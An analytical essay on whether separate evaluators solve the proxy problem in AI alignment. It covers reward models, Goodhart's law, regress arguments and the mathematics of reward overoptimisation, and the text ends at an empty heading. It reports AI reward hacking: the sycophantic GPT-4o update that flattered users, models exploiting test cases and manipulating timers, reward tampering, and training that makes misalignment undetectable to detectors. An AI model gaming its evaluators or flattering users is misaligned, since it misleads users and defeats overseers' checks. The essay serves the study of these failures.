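# Does a separate evaluator solve the proxy problem in AI alignment, or move it? The regress of reward functions

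## What is the proxy problem, and why add a separate evaluator?

Alignment is the effort to make an AI system do what the people who build or use it want. Most current methods score the system's behaviour and train it to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. What people want from the system, its target value, is seldom available as a number, so developers score a measurable proxy instead, such as passed tests in place of working code, or a thumbs-up in place of a helpful answer. The proxy problem is that a system trained heavily on the proxy tends to drift away from the target value. One proposed remedy is to add a separate evaluator, which is any person, program or model whose scores are used to train, select or correct the system. Developers hope that a well-chosen evaluator can judge the target value where the first proxy fails.

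### Rewards, values and reward models

Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. At each step the system takes an action and receives a number, called the reward, from a rule called the reward function. For chess, the reward function can be as simple as 1 for a win and 0 for everything else. But a reward that arrives only at the end of the game gives little guidance at move twelve, so many systems also learn a value function, which predicts the remaining reward from the current position.

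Despite its name, a value function estimates future reward, not what people value. If the reward function rewards the wrong thing, even a perfectly accurate value function predicts reward for the wrong thing. Steven Byrnes, in *The technical alignment problem* (revised 2026), distinguishes two possible failures. The reward function may not match the designers' intentions, which is a failure of outer alignment, or the learned value function may not match the reward function, which is a failure of inner alignment. A separate evaluator is mainly a remedy for failures of outer alignment.

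Most useful work, unlike a game, has no built-in score. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) points out that when a person wants a program to answer email or run a business, the objective exists only in that person's intentions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. An engineer could write a formula based on the robot's sensor readings, but a simple formula will often reward behaviour that nobody wanted.

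Their alternative was to learn the reward function from people. The system acts in a game or a simulated robot body. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A neural network is trained to give scores that predict these choices, and the system trains on those scores as its reward. These steps run concurrently, so new behaviour keeps producing new clips to compare. The network is a reward model, an evaluator learned from human judgements and used as a reward function.

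The fitting step uses the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. If the network gives clips A and B total scores of a and b, the predicted probability that the person prefers A is e^a / (e^a + e^b). For totals of 3 and 2, that probability is about 73%. If the person then picks B, training lowers A's total and raises B's. With 700 human comparisons, the simulated robots performed nearly as well as systems trained on the true reward. With 900, which took less than an hour, one of them learned to do backflips, a task for which no reward function was available.

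Developers train chatbots the same way, using written answers instead of clips, and call this reinforcement learning from human feedback. The training usually includes a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Some developers have another AI model make the comparisons. For mathematics and code, others replace the learned judge with a checker such as a unit test. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) classes all of these as proxies. Human feedback reduces many context-dependent wishes to one number, and an AI judge adds its own blind spots. A checker is objective but narrow, because it rewards the final answer regardless of how the system reached it.

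### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Byrnes retells the story of a Soviet shoe factory that had a limited supply of leather and a bonus based on the number of shoes it made, so it made huge numbers of tiny children's shoes.

Wang and colleagues write r* for the true worth of an answer and r̃ for its proxy score, and call the difference, r* − r̃, the proxy gap. The gap causes harm when it varies between answers, because a search for high scores then favours the answers that the proxy overrates. If the gap were the same for every answer, the best-scoring answer would still be the best one. On their account, high scores go together with quality early in training. Stronger optimisation pressure, meaning a harder push for high scores through training or search, then moves the system towards kinds of answer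 that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where its scores are much less reliable.

Reward hacking means scoring well by exploiting an evaluator's errors instead of serving the target value. The system doesn't have to intend this, since training reinforces whatever scored well.

In April 2025, for example, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, but withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) attributes this partly to the rewards used in training. OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mixture of reward signals, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are informative, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong,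 but they can also favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the new signal, together with the update's other changes, weakened the primary signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

The checks before launch did not stop it. Automated tests looked good, and the small number of users in a trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway and later called that the wrong decision. How much the thumbs signal contributed remains uncertain, because OpenAI describes its diagnosis as an early assessment and had changed several things at once, including the model's use of memory. Still, users seemed to approve of the model while the quality that their approval was supposed to indicate got worse.

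Leike and colleagues distinguish two kinds of reward hacking. In gaming, the system exploits a faulty reward function as it stands. In tampering, it interferes with the process that computes the reward, whether the code, the observations that go into it or the human feedback behind it. A more accurate evaluator helps against gaming, while tampering calls for better security around the evaluator. It is convenient to use "reward hacking" only for gaming and to treat tampering as a separate category. Both occur in coding tasks. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, cites reports by METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, in which some models exploited visible test cases and some manipulated the timer that measured their performance.

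### An example: summaries of medical reports

A hospital wants its patients to understand their medical reports, so it trains a system to rewrite each report as a short, plain-language summary. The goal is for patients to be correctly informed, but the hospital cannot measure this directly, so it starts by measuring reader satisfaction. Patients rate the summaries, a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and the hospital trains the system on those predictions.

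Suppose a radiologist finds a nine-millimetre nodule in a patient's lung, cannot tell what it is, and recommends another scan in three months to rule out cancer. In one summary the patient reads that the scan found a small spot, which is common and usually harmless, and that there is no reason to worry. In another the patient reads that the spot is probably harmless but could be an early cancer, so the second scan is important. Many patients will prefer the first summary. They cannot mark it down for leaving out the second scan, because that recommendation is in the report they could not follow. Training on satisfaction therefore pushes the system towards pleasant but wrong summaries.

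Summaries of this sort already exist. In *Evaluating the Quality and Understandability of Radiology Report Summaries Generated by ChatGPT* (2025), 26% of patients felt confident that they understood their original reports, against 98% for the AI-written summaries. Radiologists judged that 83% of the summaries (100 of 120) represented the original findings "extremely" or "very" well. A lower rating need not mean an error, and the study did not involve training a system on either score, so this is not reward hacking. But when 116 of 118 patients express confidence, nobody can use their answers to tell the faithful summaries from the weaker ones. A wider survey, *Large Language Models in Radiologist–Patient Communication* (2026), found a similar split across 28 studies. Clarity ratings and patients' confidence rose, while the amount of revision the summaries needed varied with the clinical setting.

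So the hospital adds an evaluator. Doctors compare a few thousand summaries with the original reports and judge whether each summary would leave the patient correctly informed. A second model learns to predict their judgements. It gives the first of the two nodule summaries a low score because doctors had marked down similar omissions in its training examples. This is a real improvement, and critics of separate evaluators have to acknowledge it. It is harder to tell which failures the new evaluator misses, because the doctors judged only the text and never met the patients who read it.

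### Where an evaluator can sit

The hospital still has to decide how to use the new score, and that choice determines how much optimisation pressure falls on the evaluator's mistakes.

The most direct way to use the evaluator's score is to make it part of the training reward, as Christiano and colleagues did with their reward model. Over many rounds of training, the system then adapts to the evaluator's errors as well as its sound judgements. If the hospital also keeps satisfaction in the reward, someone must set the weights, and the GPT-4o update shows how adding a signal can upset a balance that had been working.

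An evaluator used as a filter acts only on finished answers. For example, the system might draft sixteen summaries, and the hospital would send out the one with the highest score. This is called best-of-K, where K is the number of drafts. The hospital could instead withhold any summary that scores below a threshold. The system learns nothing about the evaluator this way, but a larger K gives more chances of producing a draft that the evaluator overrates.

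The evaluator can also be used to correct the reward function. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) sketches a system in which a neural network combines measured signals into a reward, such as heart rate, sleep and steps taken for a user who wants to get fitter. The user's feedback adjusts how the network combines them. In the hospital, the doctors' evaluator might show that summaries with no follow-up date score too high on satisfaction, and the engineers would then change the reward function. These corrections have to continue as the system learns. When Christiano and colleagues fitted a reward model only to comparisons gathered at the beginning of training, a system learning the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies. A program made those comparisons using the game's true reward, so human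 misjudgement cannot explain the result.

In an audit, by contrast, the score goes to the people who decide whether to release the system and is never used in training. Matt MacDermott's essay *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (2025) uses invented numbers to explain why this might matter. In the example, 90% of a laboratory's training ideas yield a misaligned system, and a test passes 90% of aligned systems and 10% of misaligned ones. A misaligned system needs only a tiny change to pass. If the laboratory penalises failure during training, it will probably just make the misalignment undetectable, and a system that passes will still have only about a 10% chance of being aligned. If the laboratory instead saves the test for the end, discards any system that fails and tries another idea, a system that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. This follows from Bayes'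 rule, because aligned systems that pass (0.1 × 0.9) and misaligned systems that pass (0.9 × 0.1) each make up 9% of all attempts.

An even chance is not very reassuring, and it falls under less favourable assumptions. If one system in a hundred is aligned, and aligned systems pass the test only twice as often as misaligned ones, a system that passes has a 2% chance of being aligned, as MacDermott acknowledges. One commenter objected that a laboratory's ideas are likely to succeed or fail together, in which case trying another one gains little. *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply, rejects the sharp division between training and testing because ordinary training objectives already contain many proxies for alignment, some more useful in training and others more useful when held back for testing. The division is also hard to maintain, because developers who see a bad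 audit will change the next training run, and the audit then influences training indirectly. An audit also helps only if somebody acts on it. OpenAI's expert testers carried out something close to an audit in April 2025, and the company went ahead with the launch.

### Why separation looked promising

Leike and colleagues base their case for reward models on the explicit assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. If so, people can train systems to do things that people could not do themselves. They support the assumption with an analogy from computer science. Finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once can take exponential time with known methods, but anyone can quickly check a proposed trip. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method of finding such a trip exists (the conjecture that P ≠ NP).

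They grant exceptions. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether a nodule is malignant, judging the answer is as hard as giving it, though they think judging becomes easier again once the user also demands an explanation. The analogy also has a deeper limit, because whoever checks a round trip already knows exactly what counts as one, while the hospital has no such definition of "correctly informed". It seems right that checking is often easy, but that is no evidence that the check tests for the right property.

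The other hope is that an evaluator can have information that the system and the first judges lacked. The doctors catch the missing scan because they have the original report and know how to read it, and the hospital could also give them the patient's history. Leike and colleagues would extend this with helper systems. In their example, a person judging a machine-written novel could have AI summarise the plot and check the grammar, which are both simpler tasks than writing the book. Putting the objective in its own model also has a practical advantage, because engineers can examine it apart from the behaviour it produces and tell whether a failure came from the reward model or from the system trained on it.

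These advantages don't settle where the evaluator's own standard comes from. Writing about future AI modelled on the brain, Byrnes considers a proposal to build a system whose goal is to do what its designers mean. Byrnes argues that this "doesn't eliminate Goodhart's law—it just shifts it", because somebody must still turn that goal into code. The same argument applies to the hospital's evaluator. Somebody chose the doctors, the question they answered and the summaries they read, and if another evaluator is needed to check those choices, the result is a regress.

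## What is the regress argument, and is it valid?

The doctors' evaluator depends on choices that people made, and the hospital now plans to train its system on the resulting scores. The regress argument generalises from cases like this one:

1. Hard optimisation against a proxy tends to pull a system away from the target value.
2. To correct this, developers add an evaluator, hoping that it will judge the target value itself.
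3. People have to write this evaluator, train it or keep it up to date.
4. Anything that people make in this way is itself a proxy for the target value.
5. Developers then optimise the system against the evaluator.
6. So the system tends to drift from the target value again, this time towards the evaluator's errors.

If the hospital asks senior doctors to correct the first group's judgements, steps 3 to 6 apply to the senior doctors too. Repeating the remedy produces a regress in which each evaluator needs another to check it.

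The worry is older than machine learning. *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (2024) describes supervisors who supervise supervisors as a classic problem in epistemology and economics. Economists call it the principal–agent monitoring problem, in which an owner who hires a manager to watch the staff must then find a way to watch the manager. *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016) finds the same structure in mathematics, where someone must check a proof, someone else must check the checker, and so on.

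### Demski's ladder

The best-known version of the regress argument in alignment comes from Abram Demski's *Learning Normativity* (2020), which ranks ways of giving a machine human values by sophistication.

At the lowest level, people write the values down directly. Demski expects this to fail because nobody knows exactly what to write, and a system could exploit almost anything they did write. For instance, the hospital might reward short sentences and a follow-up date, and get summaries that have both but are wrong about everything else.

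At the next level of the regress, the machine learns values from people, as the hospital's reward model does. This removes the need for a formula for a good summary, but someone still has to specify how the machine should learn. A mistake in that specification can lead the machine to tamper with the reward signal (often called wireheading) or with the people who give feedback. Even where tampering is impossible, Stuart Armstrong's no-free-lunch results limit what a machine can infer about people's values.

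At the next level, the machine learns how to learn. Demski imagines a system discovering that his feedback is worse just before lunch. The hospital's system might find the same pattern in its doctors and give less weight to their late-morning judgements. But to do so it needs some measure of which ways of learning are better, and somebody must specify that measure. The machine could learn the measure too, but it would then need another measure to guide that learning, and so on without limit.

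Demski writes that "each time we push the problem back, we seem to gain something," but each time a new specification problem appears at the higher level. He thinks the gain is real because people can give rough but useful guidance at every level. He also denies that learning requires a perfect standard. No list of rules captures all of correct English, people's sentences contain mistakes, and even qualified speakers sometimes misjudge an example. Yet nearly everyone learns their language, and some learners surpass their teachers. Demski notes that whether getting 99% of the way would be good enough for AI safety is a separate question.

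Demski's follow-up, *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* (2021), states the objection to value learning more briefly. The usual response to an imperfect objective is to have the machine learn the right one. Given the risk of tampering and Armstrong's results, Demski finds it plausible that this leaves "the same problem one level up", but he does not prove it.

The same essay considers developers who want to correct a system's reasoning as well as its answers. The easiest design adds a second level that monitors the first. People label some of the first level's patterns of thought as harmful, and the second level learns to recognise similar ones. But people give feedback only on the first level, so nobody oversees the second, and Demski sees no reason to expect harmful patterns to be rarer there than in the first. He proposes collapsing all the levels into a single learner that accepts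 feedback about every part of itself.

### Do the steps hold?

In logic, an argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not the premises are true. The regress argument is valid as far as step 6, though its premises are more open to challenge than its logic. If every evaluator is a proxy, developers optimise against it, and optimising against a proxy causes drift, then the drift will return.

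Step 4, that anything people specify is a proxy, is false as a general claim. People wrote the rules of chess, but those rules define winning, so a reward function based on the result of the game matches its target value exactly if that value is winning. If the target value is a teacher's goal that pupils enjoy chess, the number of games they win is only a proxy.

Exact matches are rare outside games and formal puzzles. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024), which compares failures of measurement in brains, businesses and evolution, gives three reasons. Often nobody can observe a goal directly, as when a hospital cannot see what a patient has understood. Nobody can foresee every consequence of a choice, such as every way a future patient might misread a sentence. And choosing consistently between options requires ranking them on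 a single scale, even when accuracy, brevity and reassurance conflict. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* adds that time is limited. For example, a journal has to decide whether to accept a study long before anyone can find out whether it will replicate.

So step 4 holds for most of the work people want from AI, but even there it doesn't show how far the proxy is from the target value. A good medical exam and a coin toss are both imperfect measures of a doctor's skill, but the exam is much more accurate.

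Step 5, that developers optimise the system against the evaluator, depends on how they use the evaluator. It holds most fully when they freeze a reward model and train the system against it. According to *The Specification Trap* (2025), that training is enough to make the frozen model out of date. An audit that developers keep out of training comes under less pressure, but the pressure could grow if rival laboratories needed to pass the same audit before a launch. *Proxyeconomics* argues that any proxy in a competitive social system becomes a target for the competitors, and the audit's score would then be such a proxy.

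Step 1, that optimisation against a proxy causes drift, is a tendency with exceptions. John and colleagues give two conditions for drift. The score must have consequences for whoever produces it, and the situation must be complex enough to offer ways to score highly without achieving the goal. Even when both conditions hold, John and colleagues describe the result as a pressure towards failure that other forces may limit. In biology, for example, some signals are hard to fake because the quality they indicate causes them.

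The argument still applies to the hospital with these qualifications. Its new evaluator is inexact, the hospital uses the scores for training, and a summary can please a doctor without informing the patient who reads it at home.

### What the argument proves

Writers on this subject conclude that the problem recurs with each new evaluator, that it gets no smaller, and that it never ends. These three conclusions are easy to confuse, but the six steps support only the first.

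Suppose, for example, that a system trained on patient satisfaction misleads 20 patients in every 100. The doctors' evaluator cuts this to 10, having senior doctors correct those judgements cuts it to 5, and each further evaluator halves it again. The problem recurs at every level, but after seven evaluators it affects about one patient in 600. Now suppose instead that the hospital adds only one evaluator, which misses exactly what the patients missed. The regress ends there, but 20 patients in every 100 are still misled.

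To show that the problem gets no smaller, a critic would need the further premise that each evaluator is at least as far from the target value as the one before it. None of the six steps compares one evaluator with another. Demski's ladder counts against the premise, since he thinks each rung gains something. Papers on new training methods often rely on the same distinction between reducing the problem and eliminating it. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes to give a model labels that describe the standard of evaluation, so that it learns to behave well under stricter oversight than its training provided. The paper concedes that the labels will describe that standard imperfectly and that the model may learn the imperfections, but replies that the method has to improve alignment, not solve it. This is a fair answer to the objection that the problem recurs, though only experiments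 can show that the method improves alignment.

A new evaluator could also make matters worse. *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* makes this objection to the strategy of first capturing what people want in a very robust grader and then training a system to pursue what the grader rewards. Such a grader must hold up when a capable system searches for its mistakes, which is much harder than judging ordinary cases well. The objection is strongest when developers use the evaluator as the whole training target, and weaker when the evaluator filters finished answers or informs an audit.

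The conclusion that the regress never ends needs different premises, namely that no evaluator is ever exact and that nothing outside the series can certify one. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) defends a strong version of this conclusion. The paper starts from Rice's theorem, a result in computer science which implies that no single procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given non-trivial property. It extends the result to whether a system will keep such a property as it modifies itself. If each supervisor is itself a general AI, it argues, the same obstacle applies to verifying the supervisor at every level. The top supervisor in a finite series is therefore uncertified, and adding supervisors without end never produces a certified one on which the rest could depend.

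Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but people do prove things about particular programs, especially ones they designed with proof in mind. The argument also concerns certification, and a supervisor that hasn't been certified may still be right nearly all the time. The theorem doesn't determine how often it will be wrong.

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) shows that certification runs into trouble even without a theorem about programs, because an evaluator must give the same verdict on any two cases it cannot tell apart. Doctors who see only the text of a summary have to give it the same mark whether the patient will understand it or panic. Worse, they get no warning, because a pass from an evaluator that is too coarse for the task looks just like a pass from an adequate one. Finding the limits of an evaluator's perception requires a sharper evaluator,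 which has limits of its own, and Mahran concludes that the regress has no privileged end point. His main theorems are about whether tests can show that a model lacks an ability, but the principle applies to any verdict. It explains why people can always ask for one more check, though it does not show that the next check will find anything serious.

### Three kinds of reply

Philosophers face the same problem with beliefs, since any reason for a belief seems to need a reason of its own. Their answers have close counterparts for reward functions.

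One reply to the regress is to find a base that needs no further judge. In chess, the final position is such a base, because nobody needs a second evaluator to decide whether checkmate is good for the winner. Elsewhere, the base would have to be evidence that neither the system nor its evaluator produced. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey of how AI models train on automated rewards, makes a similar point. Rewards derived from a model can reinforce that model's mistakes, so a model that keeps training on its own judgments needs evidence that stays independent of "both actor and judge". For the hospital, the evidence could be whether patients turn up for the second scan. Attendance is independent of anyone's opinion of the summary, although somebody still has to decide that attendance is what matters.

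Another reply is that the series may be endless, but its errors should shrink. *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* argues that no mathematical proof is beyond all doubt, but mathematicians can make one as reliable as they like by checking it more. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* makes a related argument about AI. If evaluating work is easier than producing it, people can supervise a system that does better alignment research than they do, and use its results to align the next system. The first system therefore only has to be good enough to make further progress.

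For errors to shrink, each check must catch a large share of what the earlier checks missed. In the invented hospital example, every new evaluator caught half of the remaining misleading summaries. If the senior doctors overlook the same cases as the junior ones, because both groups read the text and never meet the patients, the error rate stays at 10 in 100 however many doctors the hospital adds. Errors could also increase again if a more capable system found mistakes faster than the checks removed them.

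The remaining reply is mutual checking, in which developers have several evaluators check one another instead of stacking them, so that none has the final word. Demski wants something like this inside a single system, where hypotheses would judge each other and themselves instead of sitting on separate levels. Mahran gives a reason to think that a group can achieve more than its best member. If two evaluators can each tell apart cases that look the same to the other, together they can distinguish more than either could alone. The danger is that they agree because they share a mistake. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, errors that arise when a model and its evaluator train together can carry over to judges from different model families.

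These replies work best in combination. Mutual checking is more convincing when at least one member has contact with a base, and a shrinking series requires some way to measure whether its errors are shrinking.

### The same structure outside AI

John and colleagues open with a campaign against rats. In 1902 French officials in Hanoi, afraid of plague, began to pay for every dead rat. The number of corpses soared, but the rat population seemed unaffected. When the corpses became a nuisance, the officials paid for tails instead and opened the scheme to all residents, who adapted to the new measure. Soon people saw live rats without tails, perhaps left alive to breed, and some residents farmed rats for the bounty. When the scheme ended, the farmers released their now worthless rats and the rat population surged.

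In the paper's general scheme, a regulator has a goal and rewards or selects agents according to a proxy. In large organisations these relationships are nested, and the proxy at one level becomes the goal at the next. In the paper's example, a company's managers want profit and use sales revenue to measure it. Revenue becomes the goal of the sales department, which rewards its staff for the number of telephone calls they make. The number of calls then becomes the goal of the salespeople, who may lose sales by cutting conversations short to fit in more calls. The department can also inflate its revenue with an accounting trick. The proxy problem can therefore appear at every level, as the regress argument implies.

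Yet many companies make a profit. John and colleagues attribute this to a constraint from above. A company whose internal measures stray too far from profit may go bankrupt, which gives its managers a reason to watch revenue and the department a reason to watch how its staff make calls. They call this a proxy cascade. The market acts as a base for the regress, since it can close a failing company without anyone having to vouch for it. The sales example is an illustration, not data, and they present their biological versions of the cascade as initial ideas.

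Evolution seems to combine a base with mutual checking. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, builds on the psychologist Donald Campbell's idea of "vicarious selectors", internal mechanisms that stand in for natural selection. Taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a bitter berry before poison can kill it. Taste is a proxy and sometimes fails, as when a poisonous fruit is sweet. But natural selection removes animals that make such mistakes systematically, and evolution has added other selectors to each crude one, such as smell, pain, memory and foresight. On Heylighen's account, these selectors support one another but never combine into a single score.

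Neither case suggests that regulators and agents stop adapting to each other. John and colleagues describe a "proxy treadmill", in which agents find an easier way to produce the proxy, the regulator demands more of it or adds a new requirement, and the agents adapt again. In early pregnancy, for example, a mother's body once used a hormone as a sign that the embryo was viable. Embryos evolved to produce a mimic of the hormone, and after several rounds of adaptation they now make it in enormous quantities, which mothers' bodies require. Drug companies likewise kept finding ways around regulations during the twentieth century, yet medicines became much safer than they were when people sold arsenic as a universal cure. The drug case is good evidence that a problem can recur for decades while its harm declines.

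These examples cannot supply a base that serves the target value of an AI system. Natural selection favours reproduction, which is not the same as a good life, and markets reward profit even when production pollutes a river. In *Proxy failure as a feature of adaptive control systems*, a commentary on the paper, Pernu (2024) argues that whether a proxy fails depends on how broadly one views the system. A company that sells an addictive snack has a working measure of profit but a poor measure of its customers' health. The same could happen with chatbots. Users in OpenAI's trial seemed to like the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, so a market that rewarded companies for pleasing their users might well have favoured it.

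## How much does an evaluator's error cost when a system is optimised against it?

The regress argument shows that the proxy problem returns with each new evaluator, but not how large the problem is. Its size depends on how large the evaluator's errors are and how optimisation pressure affects them. The errors can waste only part of the effort, cancel the whole gain, or leave people worse off than before.

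### Value plus error

Any evaluator's score can be written as

score = target value + error

where the error is whatever the evaluator adds to, or takes off, the true worth of an answer. (It is the proxy gap of Wang and colleagues with the sign reversed.) Selecting for a high score therefore means selecting partly for value and partly for error.

In the simplest case, value and error both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and are independent of each other. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove that the real share of any gain in score is then

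variance of value / (variance of value + variance of error)

Variance measures how widely a quantity spreads around its average. If the variance of the evaluator's error across the hospital's summaries equals the variance of their worth, half of any gain in score is real. If a better evaluator cuts the error's variance to a quarter, the real share rises to 1 / (1 + 1/4), or four fifths. Cutting it to a quarter again would raise the share to sixteen seventeenths, and further cuts would bring it closer to one without reaching it.

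Suppose the worth of the hospital's drafts has a standard deviation of one point, and the hospital sends out the highest-scoring of sixteen. With the first evaluator, the winner scores about 2.5 points above the average draft but is only 1.25 points better. With the second, it scores about 2 points above average and is 1.6 points better. A perfect evaluator would find a draft 1.8 points better, so the second evaluator captures most of the available gain. Choosing from more drafts widens the gap between score and worth, but the winner's worth keeps rising. When the first evaluator chooses from a thousand drafts, the winner scores 4.6 points above average and is 2.3 points better.

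The effect of an evaluator's error depends heavily on whether the error is independent of value. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies the case where value and error are normally distributed and correlated. It finds that value still rises without limit as the score rises, provided that value varies more than error does. When error varies more, optimisation can reduce value. Suppose that the variance of value is 1, the variance of error is 4, and each point of value lost adds one and a half points of error on average. Each extra point of score then lowers value by a quarter of a point on average. Patient satisfaction could behave like this if leaving out bad news made a summary worse but raised its rating.

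Majka and El-Mhamdi show that, even in the favourable case, the correlation between score and value fades among the highest-scoring answers. The evaluator can still pick out a good group of answers, but it becomes nearly useless for ranking them.

### Rare, enormous errors

Under a normal distribution, fewer than 1% of values at least four standard deviations above the mean are also at least five above it. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* uses this fact to explain why normally distributed errors are fairly safe. A very high score usually comes from a moderately good answer with a moderately large error, because an extreme amount of either is very unlikely.

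Other distributions, such as those of financial returns, have heavy tails: the probability of exceeding a given level falls more slowly than any exponential curve. When a sum of heavy-tailed quantities is huge, it is usually because one of them is huge. So if an evaluator's errors have heavy tails and the values have much lighter ones, the top-scoring answers will mostly be those the evaluator overrates most. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if value and error are also independent, strong enough selection yields answers no better on average than unselected ones.

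In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call the law weak when over-optimising is useless and strong when it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example of the strong form, in which the evaluator tends to make its largest errors on the worst answers and selection drives value down to its minimum.

To limit such damage, developers rely on the penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. They usually measure the drift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

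KL = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

Here P(x) is the probability that the trained system gives answer x, Q(x) is the probability that the starting model gives it, and the sum runs over all answers. The divergence is zero if the two probabilities are the same for every answer, and grows as the trained system more often gives answers that the starting model seldom gave. If one kind of summary goes from 1% of the output to half of it, the divergence is about 1.6 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Best-of-K has a divergence of log K − (K − 1)/K, or about 1.8 nats for sixteen drafts. In training, developers typically maximise the average score minus a constant times the KL divergence.

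Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty can fail completely. If the starting model's scores have heavy tails and a finite average, then for any target average score, however high, and any KL limit, however small, there is a system that reaches the target within the limit.

Suppose the probability of a score above t is 1/t². One answer in a million then scores above 1,000. If training raises that proportion to one in a hundred, the average score rises by about 20 points, with a divergence of 0.08 nats. One answer in a trillion scores above a million. If training instead raises that proportion to one in a hundred thousand, the average again rises by about 20 points, but the divergence is only 0.00015 nats. Rarer and more extreme answers therefore give the same gain with less divergence. If scores were normally distributed, the same gain would require more divergence as the answers became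 more extreme, because extreme answers become rare much faster.

If the target value has light tails, such a small divergence can hardly change its average. The resulting system has an enormous average score but is worth no more than the starting model. The theorem assumes that the score depends only on the finished text, which is roughly true of most chatbot training, and it doesn't require error and value to be independent. But it only shows that such systems exist. Kwa and colleagues think that real training would more likely increase both the score and the divergence, possibly with some gain in value. Capping the score would also prevent this outcome, but a cap can distort the goal. For example, a trading program with capped rewards would get the same score for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

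Their contrasting theorem concerns errors that are light-tailed and independent of value. If value itself has no upper limit, optimising harder by relaxing the KL penalty then raises the average value without limit.

The independence assumption again matters a great deal, as a counterexample in the same paper shows. Suppose that value is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the evaluator scores an answer perfectly if its value is more than one point from the mean. For the middling answers, its errors average zero but have a standard deviation of 2. Only about one answer in a billion is truly worth 6 points or more, so nearly every score above 6 belongs to a middling answer with a large positive error. Even under the strongest selection, the average value of the selected answers never rises above one point. (The limit is one, not zero as Kwa and colleagues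 state, but value stops rising either way.) An evaluator can therefore be unbiased, have no heavy-tailed errors and judge excellent work perfectly, and still fail when a system is optimised against it.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one small and one medium-sized, for heavy tails. On 16,000 texts written by a chatbot, the medium-sized model's scores looked roughly normal. A search for texts with extremely high scores found none high enough to produce the catastrophe. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) also describes common open reward models as roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts, and its experiments had to create heavy tails artificially. This evidence is limited, since nobody can search every possible text and companies' private reward models may differ. But it suggests that dependence between error and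 value, more than heavy tails, explains why optimisation against reward models goes wrong in practice.

### Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiment

In 2022 Gao and colleagues measured how far a system can be optimised against a reward model before the results get worse. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters, trained on human labels, in place of people and treated its scores as the target. This "gold standard" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used the labels to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a system against each smaller model, using either best-of-K or reinforcement learning, and tracked the system's score from the gold model.

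The gold score typically rose at first and then fell, while the small model's score continued to rise. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted two curves to the gold score:

- best-of-K: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The constant α describes the early gain, and β describes how quickly the evaluator's errors reduce it. The best-of-K curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the curve's form using values of K up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for K up to 60,000.

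Independent, normally distributed errors cannot produce a fall of this kind. Gao and colleagues, like Wang and colleagues, mainly attribute it to answers that are unfamiliar to the reward model. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well after it has stopped helping.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so more optimisation was possible before the gold score fell. More data also helped, but only beyond about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, the reward models did little better than chance. Going through the same comparisons four times made no difference. A larger system gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

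Reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence than best-of-K, so the same divergence does not mean the same optimisation pressure under both methods. The experiments used GPT-3 models, and Gao and colleagues warn that their curves may not hold for systems that can deliberately manipulate an evaluator.

The gold standard was also a reward model. One example asks, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten drafts, the winning answer was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With a hundred, it was an answer about a tornado, which scored −0.34. With 30,000, it was an answer about potholes, which scored 0.55, higher than the correct answer. One riddle proves little, but it illustrates a kind of error that the curves don't measure. They show how far a system optimised for one reward model drifts from another, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the gap between the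 gold standard and what people want would come on top of that.

### What better evaluators buy

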